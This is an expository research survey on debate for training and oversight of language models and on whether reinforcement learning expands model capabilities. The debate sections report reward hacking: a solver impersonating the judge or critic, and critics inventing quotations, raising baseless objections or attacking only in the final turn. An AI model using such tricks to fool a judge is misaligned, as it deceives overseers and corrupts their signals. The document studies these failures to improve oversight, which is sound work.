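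For training, the more relevant comparison is between DPO on pairs from the full debate and DPO on pairs labelled by the first-round vote. Samanta and colleagues ran both on four models and two datasets, and the debate pairs gave larger gains in all eight cases, by 1.4 to 14.4 points. However, the researchers did not match the number of samples. A two-round debate among three copies produces six responses per problem, while the first-round vote uses three.

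## Debate before a judge when answers cannot be checked

In cooperative debate, a wrong majority produces a wrong training label. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a different kind of debate, in which two copies of a model argue against each other and a judge decides who wins. It is meant for tasks where a person can't recognise a good answer without help.

In the original version, both players state an answer and then take turns making short statements. Recent experiments mostly use a simpler form. One player, the *solver*, writes a solution, the other, the *critic*, argues that it is wrong, and a judge decides whether to accept it. The judge can be weaker than both players. If $r$ is the share of the judge's votes that accept the solution, the payoffs are

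$$R_{\text{solver}} = r, \qquad R_{\text{critic}} = 1 - r.$$

If six of eight votes accept the solution, the solver gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The payoffs always add up to 1, so the critic can gain only by getting the solution rejected, even when it is correct.

### Why honest criticism might win

Irving and colleagues base the proposal on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. A critic needs to find only one flaw to refute a wrong solution, and the judge then has to check only the disputed step.

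One example is counting the prime numbers below a million. Suppose the judge can add and can test whether one number is prime, but can't test every number in the range. The solver gives the total and the count for each half of the range. The judge can check that the two counts add up to the total, so if the total is wrong, at least one of the counts is wrong too, and the critic points to it. The solver then splits that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds, the dispute is about a single number, which the judge can test. If the solver told the truth from the start, the critic can't win.

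Irving and colleagues also describe the advantage in terms of complexity theory. Let $H(q, x, y)$ be 1 if the judge accepts solution $x$ to question $q$ after hearing objection $y$. The solver wins a two-step debate under perfect play if

$$\exists x\, \forall y:\; H(q, x, y) = 1,$$

that is, if some solution survives every possible objection. Each further round adds another alternation. With enough rounds and perfect play, a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. A judge who only checks a proposed answer is limited to NP, a class contained in PSPACE and widely believed to be smaller.

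*AI Safety via Debate* presents its theory as an analogy, because trained models do not play perfectly. The theory also let the honest player use an exponential amount of computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives protocols in which a polynomial amount is enough, even if the dishonest player uses exponentially more.

A critic can be useful for training without always being honest. Suppose a judge alone accepts 90% of correct solutions and 60% of wrong ones, so a correct solution earns 0.3 more reward on average. A critic that exposes many real errors, but also persuades the judge to reject some correct solutions, might lower these rates to 80% and 20%. The solver's average reward falls, but a correct solution now earns 0.6 more than a wrong one. The critic does harm if its false objections become about as persuasive as its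 true ones.

The first experiment used images of handwritten digits, not language. When the judge, a classifier, saw only six pixels of an image, debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. Later, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) applied self-play to language models. The debaters defended assigned answers to reading-comprehension questions, and half of those answers were wrong, so the study measured the judge's accuracy, not whether a solver learned to give better answers.

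### Google DeepMind's training experiment

A policy trained against a model judge, as in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, a form of *reward hacking*. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a critic could prevent this. They trained a policy of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems similar to those in the AIME competition.

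The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that did not change during training. It solved 66.7% of the validation problems on its own. The policy's accuracy started slightly below that and soon passed it. The true answers were used to measure accuracy but not in debate training.

The same policy played solver and critic, with different prompts. Each player could reason privately before writing a response that the judge could see. The judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct, and the average vote set the payoffs. About half of each batch trained the solver by comparing several solutions to one problem, each with its own critique. The other half trained the critic by comparing several critiques of one solution.

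| Source of the reward | Peak validation accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after a critique | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with true answers. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is higher than the judge's alone, which they acknowledge is overconfident because they treat several attempts at the same question as independent. The comparison pools four debate runs with different word limits and prompts, and three runs with the judge alone. The figure for true answers comes from one run.

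The larger difference appeared after accuracy peaked. Accuracy stayed near its peak with debate, but with the judge alone it fell while the reward kept rising. The solver learned to add comments in which it pretended to be the judge or the critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of responses by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

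Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

$$\text{MCC} = (a_c - a_w)\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{s(1-s)}}.$$

Here $a_c$ and $a_w$ are the shares of correct and wrong solutions that the judge accepts, $q$ is the share of all solutions that are correct, and $s$ is the share of all solutions accepted. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge that accepts 63 of them and 12 of the 30 wrong ones has an MCC of 0.53. If it later accepts the same 63 correct solutions but 27 of the wrong ones, its MCC falls to zero, because it accepts 90% of both kinds. MCC fell steadily when the judge worked alone but stayed stable for much longer with debate.

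This stability matters more in practice than the two-point gain in peak accuracy, because a developer without true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop training there.

Debate took more training steps to reach its peak. The researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value to keep the two-player training stable, and only half of each batch trained the solver. Accuracy also levelled off below the level reached by training with true answers, for reasons they could not identify.

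They then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Without a critique, the weakened judge was much easier to fool. A critique helped, and letting the solver rebut it helped further, bringing accuracy close to that of the ordinary judge with one critique. A rebuttal made no difference with the ordinary judge.

In another test, the solver was instructed to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and the solver reached about the same peak accuracy as before. This is a mild test of misaligned behaviour, because the reward worked directly against the instruction from the first step.

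They also showed the judge two solutions and rewarded the one it preferred, as when building preference pairs. The policy learned to exploit this judge faster than it exploited a judge that scored solutions separately. Seeing a correct solution beside a wrong one did not stop the judge from choosing on other grounds. This test was preliminary, but it suggests that comparing answers doesn't by itself make a weak judge harder to fool.

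### When the critic exploits the judge

The critic can fool the judge too. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, report that accuracy collapsed in early runs without a limit on the critic's visible response. The judge favoured long arguments, so the critic's critiques became much longer and it won on almost every prompt. They point out that the critic has an advantage because it sees the solution before it writes, while the solver must prepare for any objection.

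A critic that always wins also removes the training signal, because every solution then gets a reward of zero, even the correct ones.

The main experiments therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised longer ones. This kept the game balanced, but the critic still used bold text and capital letters, and quibbled over the wording of problems. Against the weakened judge, it invented quotations from the solution. Its default prompt instructed it to confirm correct solutions, but it rarely did so late in training because the payoff rewarded only rejection.

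Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that the critic may lie. They keep only the solver's first response after training, so they want the critic to attack as strongly as possible. However, they worry that a word limit may prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error, which the judge would miss.

In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues used true answers to train the critic against a fixed solver, and it learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. But when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's votes were noisy or because the judge tended not to change its verdict. A critic that can find a solution's errors therefore still depends on the judge responding to its explanations.

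Kenton and colleagues compare their results with a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues (2026), who trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct on the MATH dataset with a weaker judge. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with harsh, baseless objections, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In a four-turn version, the critic learned to agree with the solution at first and attack it in the last turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

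The solver can improve even when the judge rejects most correct solutions. If the judge accepts 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones, correct solutions still get more reward on average, although the difference is small and the updates are noisy. Another weakness of that study's evidence is that the untrained model could already solve most of the problems. Wells and colleagues limited each response to 768 tokens, which made the model less accurate and left room for improvement.

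### When a critique helps the judge

Training changes the solver, the critic and the rewards together, so it is hard to see what the critique contributes. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied the judge's labels without training any model. A strong model wrote a solution, and a second copy of it, the critic, chose whether to agree with the solution and explained why. A weaker model, the judge, then labelled the solution correct or incorrect.

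They scored the labels with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and wrong solutions, so a judge that accepts everything scores poorly. They mainly compared debate with *consultancy*, in which the solver defends its own solution and there is no critic. Across five pairs of models on programming and logic tasks, debate beat consultancy by 7 to 16 points for three pairs and made no significant difference for the other two.

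On the three pairs where debate helped, the critic classified solutions better than the judge did when the judge saw only the solution. On the other two, the critic had almost no advantage, and the judge also did less checking itself when it had a critique. The smaller gpt-oss model had verified the solution in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in 16–31% of those with one. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs are too few to separate the effect of the critic's advantage from that of the models' general ability.

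A follow-up post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), added mathematics and reported gains over consultancy in five of eight cases. The table shows the judge's macro-F1 with only the solution, with the critic's opening verdict added, and after a full debate with rebuttals.

| Task | Debater and judge | Solution only | With opening verdict | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
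| Logic | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | 0.661 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | 0.641 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, 20B | 0.789 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, 20B | 0.750 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

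Where debate helped, the opening verdict provided nearly all of the gain, and rebuttals added little or nothing. A single critique therefore works about as well for labelling solutions and uses much less compute.

Whether debate appears to help also depends on what it is compared with. Elasky and colleagues count gpt-oss on mathematics as a success because debate scored 0.746 and consultancy 0.682. But the same judge scored 0.750 when it saw only the solution. In consultancy, the solver's defence of its own work had misled the judge, and debate only brought the score back to about the solution-only level. A trainer deciding whether to add a critic to an ordinary model judge should therefore compare debate with the solution-only scores. Debate clearly beats them in only four of the eight cases.

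The judge may also be copying the critic's verdict without checking it. With Qwen3.5-122B as the critic, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Some of this drop is expected, since the critic is more likely to be wrong on harder problems.

In the comments on the post, one reader objected that a critic free to agree is only part of a more elaborate grading system, and Elasky confirmed that the game is not adversarial. The experiments therefore measure the value of a critique from a model that, unlike a critic trained with the payoff $1 - r$, has no incentive to mislead the judge.

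### Simulating training by selection

Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment (2026) imitated the effect of debate training by selecting among samples, without updating any model. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, at a cost of about $500 per question. A weaker judge gave each solution a score $J(a, c)$ after reading solution $a$ and critique $c$. With unlimited selection, the solver and critic would arrive at

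$$\max_a \min_c J(a, c),$$

the solution that does best against its strongest critique. The researchers approximated this by choosing the best of up to 20 solutions and the strongest of up to ten critiques.

When the judge worked without a critic, choosing the solutions it rated highest lowered accuracy on programming questions. Adding a critic removed this effect. Rebuttals raised accuracy further on programming questions and visual puzzles but lowered it on Lean proofs. Choosing the strongest critique instead of a typical one made no clear difference overall, although the test covered only 28 questions and could have missed a small effect.

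This appears to conflict with the DeepMind study, in which preliminary runs with frozen critics did no better than the judge alone. But selection only chooses among the answers of a fixed solver, whereas training lets the solver learn over thousands of questions how to get past a particular critic. Gould and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect tricks that work across many questions. A fixed critic may therefore be good enough for choosing among a model's existing answers but not for a long training run. Only comparing fixed and trained critics in training runs on the same problems could settle this.

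### What debate offers when every attempt fails

None of these experiments tests debate on tasks that the solver almost never completes. The DeepMind policy already solved nearly two-thirds of its problems, so the experiment tested the quality of the reward rather than whether the policy could find a first correct answer. Gould and colleagues limited their main questions to those Sonnet had solved at least once in eight attempts.

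When correct solutions are rare, a judge's false acceptances outnumber them, just as a verifier's do. Suppose 0.1% of solutions are correct, the judge accepts 90% of those, and a critic reduces the share of wrong solutions the judge accepts from 30% to 5%. The share of accepted solutions that are correct rises only from 0.3% to 1.8%.

Improving the judge can't provide a signal when all the attempts are wrong. The DeepMind judge ruled only on the final answer, so a perfect judge would reject all eight failures in a group and give each a reward of zero, as a verifier does. An imperfect judge might give one failure three votes and the rest none, but the difference would come from the judge's mistakes, and training on it would teach the policy to persuade the judge. Kenton and colleagues suspect that tricks for fooling a judge carry over between questions more easily than mathematical skill does,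 so the policy could learn such tricks on easier problems and use them on a hard one.

To rank failures usefully, the debate has to be about something other than the final answer, such as where the reasoning first goes wrong. Suppose a solution to the counting problem has $T$ steps and the critic convinces the judge that step $k$ contains the first error. One possible payoff is

$$R_{\text{solver}} = \frac{k-1}{T}, \qquad R_{\text{critic}} = 1 - \frac{k-1}{T}.$$

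An attempt with the right recurrence and an arithmetic slip at step 9 of 12 would score 0.67, and an unsupported guess would score 0. The critic would gain by finding the earliest error. If it claimed an error in a sound step, the solver could defend that step, and the judge would need to check only that part. This gives eight failed attempts different rewards without an answer key. But the solver could gain by adding trivial steps, as it could with summed scores from a process reward model.

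*CoRPO* (2025) identifies a further risk in any method that ranks failures this way. GRPO gives a positive advantage to any attempt that scores above its group's average, even a wrong one. If seven failures score 0 and the eighth scores 0.67, the eighth gets an advantage of 2.6, the same as a lone correct solution would get. The paper argues that a failed attempt should never receive a positive advantage. A trainer could follow that rule by giving the best failure an advantage of zero and the others negative advantages, which would still favour the best failure.

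The closest existing test has a judge but no debate. In *Stepwise Guided Policy Optimization* (2025), a judge model compares each step of a failed attempt with a reference solution to find the error, so groups of failures can still provide a training signal. The paper reports that this covers more hard problems than GRPO. Taking a majority vote on the error's location across several independent evaluations by the judge, QwQ-32B, made the results more stable. However, the method needs a written solution, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) also draws on groups of eight failures, but uses a diagnosis of them for self-distillation instead of ranking them.

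Without a reference solution, the critic would have to find the first error in an attempt at a problem that the same model can't solve. This may sometimes be possible, because checking a step can be easier than thinking of it. In the programming and logic tests by Elasky and colleagues, models that solved 60–74% of problems classified solutions correctly 76–91% of the time, but those averages include many problems that the models could solve. When Maniparambil and colleagues asked Qwen3-1.7B for critiques, it usually missed the marked errors even when it was shown the solution, so a weak policy may be a poor critic on the problems where it needs one.

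## Whether the trained model solves problems it could not solve before

Many of the methods above raise a model's score on problems it used to fail, but researchers disagree about why. Some think reinforcement learning mostly makes existing successes more frequent, an effect often called *sharpening*. For example, a model that already solved a problem in 2% of attempts might solve it in 60% after training. Others think training can also produce solutions that the starting model would practically never sample.

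If training only makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, then pretraining has already determined which problems it can solve. Developers would then gain more from better pretraining or a stronger teacher than from better exploration.

### Why the test uses many attempts

Both sides expect training to raise accuracy on a single attempt, but they disagree about its effect on pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, when $k$ is large. If the starting model, or *base model*, already solves a problem 2% of the time, its pass@256 is 99.4%, so raising the success rate to 60% adds almost nothing at $k = 256$. If the solution is new, the base model's pass@256 should be near zero. Researchers therefore sample both models hundreds of times per problem and check whether the base model's pass@k catches up with the trained model's.

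In these studies, "could not solve" can only mean that the base model did not solve the problem in the stated number of attempts, because no finite number of attempts $k$ can prove that its success rate $p$ was exactly zero. A language model gives every token some probability, so any correct solution of finite length has some chance of appearing. Even after 1,024 failures in a row, the success rate could plausibly be as high as 0.29%.

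### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made the best-documented case for sharpening. For mathematics, they compared Llama-3.1-8B and the 7B, 14B and 32B Qwen2.5 base models with versions trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH. On all six benchmarks, the trained models did better with one attempt per problem ($k = 1$), but the base models caught up and then overtook them once $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, the 32B base model solved about 9% more of the problems at $k = 128$. Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, two models known for strong AIME results, led by nearly 30% at small $k$ but also lost that lead as $k$ grew. The pattern was the same for programming problems and questions about images.

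Lucky guesses could account for some of this. Random guessing would get the right answer to 64% of AIME problems at $k = 1{,}024$. A model whose wrong answers vary more also gets more lucky hits, which favours the base model. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems with success rates below 5%. On GSM8K, each model solved 25 such problems, with at least one sound derivation for 24 of the base model's and 23 of the trained model's. On AIME 2024, the counts were five out of six for the base model, leaving out one unclear case, and four out of six for the trained model. The AIME sample is tiny, but the programming results support the same conclusion, because a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

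They also found that the base models gave reasonable probabilities to the solutions the trained models wrote. Models trained on a stronger teacher's solutions, by contrast, did solve a wider range of problems than their base models.

### Gains that an average can hide

Average pass@k can fall even when the model learns to solve new problems, if it loses the ability to solve a larger number of others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* tracks which problems Qwen2.5-Math-7B solves over a training run. The researchers tested the model on 976 problems from outside the training set, with 256 attempts at each. The base model never solved 265 of them. By the end of training, the model solved 38 of those 265 at least once, but it no longer solved 152 of the 711 that the base model had solved.

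Some of the 38 gains are probably luck. Suppose a problem's success rate did not change, and the two batches of 256 attempts contain $c$ successes in total. The chance that all of them fall in the second batch is

$$\binom{256}{c}\bigg/\binom{512}{c},$$

which is 50% for one success, 25% for two and 3% for five. Of the 38 newly solved problems, 21 had a single success and only three had five or more. Even a few cases with five successes could turn up by chance among 265 problems. One problem had at least ten, for which the chance is below 0.1%. The losses are better established, since the base model had solved 32 of the 152 lost problems five or more times.

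According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026), *ProRL* (2025) argues that prolonged reinforcement learning can enable a model to solve some problems that the base model fails even with extensive sampling.

Longer training alone isn't enough, though. In the run with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, going from five passes through the training data to 20 raised average pass@1 on two benchmarks only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. By the end, the model was solving 64% of its training problems at least seven times out of eight, so a long run on problems like these mostly repeats what the model can already do.

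### Shortcuts missing from the pretraining data

Nobody knows exactly what an ordinary language model's pretraining data contained. Abdulsalam and colleagues avoided this problem by training a small model from scratch on an artificial rewriting system with 20 symbols. Each symbol expands into one of up to three strings, such as b into dff, and each string contracts back to a single symbol. Each step in the pretraining data was a randomly chosen expansion or contraction.

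In the reinforcement learning stage, the model received a long string and had to contract it to the right symbol within 256 tokens. The reward depended on the format and the final symbol, but not on whether each step followed the rules. The problems had five levels of difficulty. The shortest step-by-step solution fit within the token limit only at the first level, so the model needed a shortcut at the higher levels. Training used the first three levels, and the test used 16 new problems from each of the five.

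In 1,024 attempts per problem, the base model solved ten of the 16 problems at the first level, three at the second, one at the third and none at the fourth or fifth. After GRPO, the model solved problems at the two hardest levels within 16 attempts. Luck is unlikely to explain this, because the base model failed all 16,384 attempts at each of those levels, which puts its average success rate there below about 0.02%. At that rate, 16 attempts per problem would solve at most 0.3% of the problems.

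The reward did not depend on the steps, so the trained model could still have succeeded by breaking the rules. Abdulsalam and colleagues checked every rewrite against them. A valid shortcut either merges consecutive contractions, such as bae → bc → a, or performs separate contractions at once. They counted any other shortcut as invalid. Early successes used mostly single contractions. Merged contractions became more common after about 5,000 training iterations and overtook single ones by about 12,500. By the end, the model was mostly reusing shortcuts it had found earlier, and invalid rewrites remained rare.

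Fine-tuning the model on its own correct attempts gave faster progress at first, but then levelled off and produced many more invalid rewrites. Fine-tuning copies everything in a successful attempt, including any invalid step, whereas GRPO also uses the failures. For a feature such as a particular rewrite, the strength and direction of the GRPO update depend on

$$\frac{c_F}{c} - \frac{w_F}{G-c},$$

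where $c_F$ of the group's $c$ correct rollouts and $w_F$ of its $G - c$ wrong ones contain the feature. Suppose an invalid rewrite appears in one of two correct rollouts and five of six wrong ones. The difference is 0.50 − 0.83, so GRPO makes the rewrite less likely, while fine-tuning would copy it. With only one success in the group, GRPO reinforces every feature of that rollout unless all the failures share it.

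Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits. They first taught the model to remove one gate at a time, using meaningless names for the gates so that it couldn't rely on what it already knew. This version solved 39 of 40 circuits whose step-by-step solutions fit the token limit, but it rarely solved circuits with longer solutions, even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at each of four harder levels within 16 attempts. All of these solutions used a valid shortcut. The model also tried a shortcut that training had never required and used it correctly on seven of nine circuits.

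These experiments are the clearest evidence for the second side, but the token limit puts their problems out of reach, and with more tokens the base model might solve many of them by ordinary steps. Qu and colleagues warned about such problems because a model can learn to solve them by compressing its reasoning. The shortcuts also depended on suitable pretraining. They emerged less readily when the pretraining data contained as many contractions but fewer in a row. Reinforcement learning built new procedures out of familiar steps rather than finding a step the model had never learned.

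### Problems that stay unlearned after a success

Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, found many hard problems that models did not learn even when some of their rollouts were correct, contrary to what much of the work on such problems assumes. They called a problem hard if the starting model solved it in fewer than 10% of attempts, and unlearnable if the success rate was still below 10% at the end of training, although training had produced at least one correct rollout. They trained each model three times and counted a problem as learned or unlearnable only if all three runs agreed.

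| Model | Hard problems learned | Unlearnable | No correct rollout in at least one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 25.6% | 30.2% | 23.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 31.6% | 21.9% | 37.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14.2% | 16.7% | 47.2% |

The remaining 9–22% changed class between runs. Even so, roughly half of the consistently classified problems with correct rollouts stayed unlearned.

Chen and colleagues then tried several remedies. They sampled four times as many rollouts and reused old successes, so that every group contained exactly one correct rollout and seven wrong ones. They also loosened the clipping limit, removed the penalty for moving away from the original model, and trained on the unlearnable problems alone with groups of 64. None of these changes closed the gap. The starting model gave correct rollouts on unlearnable problems about the same probability as those on other problems,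 so extremely low probability does not explain the failure either.

Next, they compared the updates that different problems produce. For each problem, they sampled 1,000 rollouts from the starting model, kept the correct ones and averaged their gradients into one vector $g_i$. The cosine similarity between two problems,

$$\frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert g_j\rVert},$$

is 1 if their updates point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. A low similarity means that practice on one does little for the other. Easy problems had very similar updates. The updates for unlearnable problems resembled neither those for other groups nor one another. A learnable problem can therefore benefit from training on thousands of others, but an unlearnable one depends almost entirely on its own few successes.

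Some of this difference may be noise. The average gradient for a problem that the model solves 1% of the time comes from about ten correct rollouts, compared with about 80 for a problem that it solves 8% of the time. An average of ten gradients is less precise, which lowers its similarity to everything else.

Flawed reasoning may be another cause. GPT-5-mini graded the reasoning in rollouts with correct answers and gave lower marks to those on unlearnable problems, and the gap widened during training. One problem asks for the volume of the region where $|x+y+z| + |x+y-z| \leq 8$ and no coordinate is negative. The left side is twice the larger of $x+y$ and $z$, so the region is a prism with a triangular base of area 8, a height of 4 and a volume of 32. The model instead described a square with corners at negative coordinates, found an area of 256, multiplied it by 1/8 without explanation and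 also got 32. Reinforcing that argument would not help the model solve any other problem.

Replaying successes only puts a correct rollout into the group, and it failed here, so other methods that do no more than this may also fail. Guided rollouts and expert solutions may contain better reasoning than the replayed successes, but fine-tuning on correct responses from outside the model did not close the gap either. GPT-5 also split the unlearnable problems into easier subproblems, which the model learned well without getting much better at the originals.

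Further pretraining may do more. Versions of Llama-3.2-3B trained on another 20 billion tokens showed more similar updates on hard problems. That comparison measured only the gradients, so it doesn't show that these versions would learn the problems. Most of the detailed analysis used a model with only half a billion parameters, and larger models may have fewer such gaps.

### Agents that work over many turns

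An agent repeatedly calls a tool or runs a program, reads the result and decides what to do next. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested whether the base model also catches up with the trained model on agent tasks. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 200 questions that require searching a set of documents, then gave each model 64 attempts per test question with up to five rounds of searching.

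| Questions, 100 of each kind | Base model solved | Trained model solved | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two separate searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

On questions of the last kind, the trained model's lead grew with $k$ instead of disappearing. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expands what an agent can do when one search builds on another. The evidence is thin, because if each changed question were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur 22% of the time. Pooling both kinds of search question gives ten gains and two losses, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

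The mathematics questions were meant as a control, since the training included no mathematics, but a version fine-tuned on expert searches solved five more of them and lost none. That net change is larger than the headline result. The evidence for a difference between the two training methods is somewhat stronger. On dependent searches, the GRPO model solved nine questions that the fine-tuned model never solved, and the reverse happened once.

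*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides broader evidence. They trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on navigation, programming, tool use and database queries. The trained models stayed ahead of the original models as $k$ rose to 128, and two other training algorithms gave the same result. But the lead depended on how many turns the models could take in each attempt. The table shows pass@8 for the 4B model before and after GRPO.

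| Task | Base, quarter of the turns | Trained, quarter of the turns | Base, all turns | Trained, all turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a grid | 30.3% | 28.7% | 61.6% | 72.4% |
| Revising a program | 34.0% | 29.2% | 48.3% | 59.0% |
| Calling tools | 3.0% | 2.5% | 26.4% | 30.2% |
| Querying a database | 23.1% | 23.1% | 33.5% | 46.0% |

Training made the 4B model better at recovering from errors, which takes extra turns, but did not improve its individual decisions in general. When both models faced the same situation, the trained model chose the better action in 46.8% of cases on the programming task and 42.8% on the grid. After a deliberately inserted mistake, it did so in 67.3% and 65.7% of cases.

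This may explain why agents differ from models that answer in one go. On a task that requires 30 successful turns, raising the success rate per turn from 70% to 95% raises the chance of completing the task from about one in 44,000 to 21%. The training only sharpened the model's use of actions that were already common, but the complete solution was practically out of reach before. In a likelihood analysis, Zhu and colleagues similarly found that the base model gave the trained model's individual actions probabilities that largely overlapped with those of its own actions, but whole successful attempts were far more probable under the trained model. Whether training adds a new ability can therefore depend on whether one measures individual actions or complete solutions.

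### What a fair test needs

To find out which model solves more problems, evaluators need to give both the same number of attempts, tokens and turns. To show that a solution was practically unavailable before training, they should give the base model many more attempts than the trained one, as in the comparison of 1,024 attempts with 16.

The sampling settings can also make a test miss a rare solution that the same model might produce during training. Yue and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 and dropped the least likely tokens, which together made up about 5% of the probability at each step. At that temperature, a token that was 180 times less likely than the leading one becomes about 5,700 times less likely, and the 5% cutoff may remove it altogether.

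The test problems should be new to the trained model, as the HMMT problems were in the POPE tests, so that remembered answers can't raise the score. If the problems were chosen because the base model failed them, the base model should also make a new set of attempts, since some of the original failures were bad luck.

Someone also has to check the reasoning, at least for the problems that decide the comparison, because a large $k$ rewards varied guessing and outcome rewards can reinforce arguments like the one about the volume. This takes much less work for programs with thorough tests and for systems in which a computer can check every step. Some apparent gains from training may also reflect better formatting. In the study that tracked the 976 problems, the base model's scores rose on every benchmark when the researchers accepted a correct answer in any of a response's answer boxes.

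Finally, detecting small gains requires large test sets and repeated training runs. Suppose training lets a model solve 3% of problems that it failed before, but makes it fail 1% that it used to solve. A test set would need about 750 problems, compared with the 30 in AIME 2025, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level.
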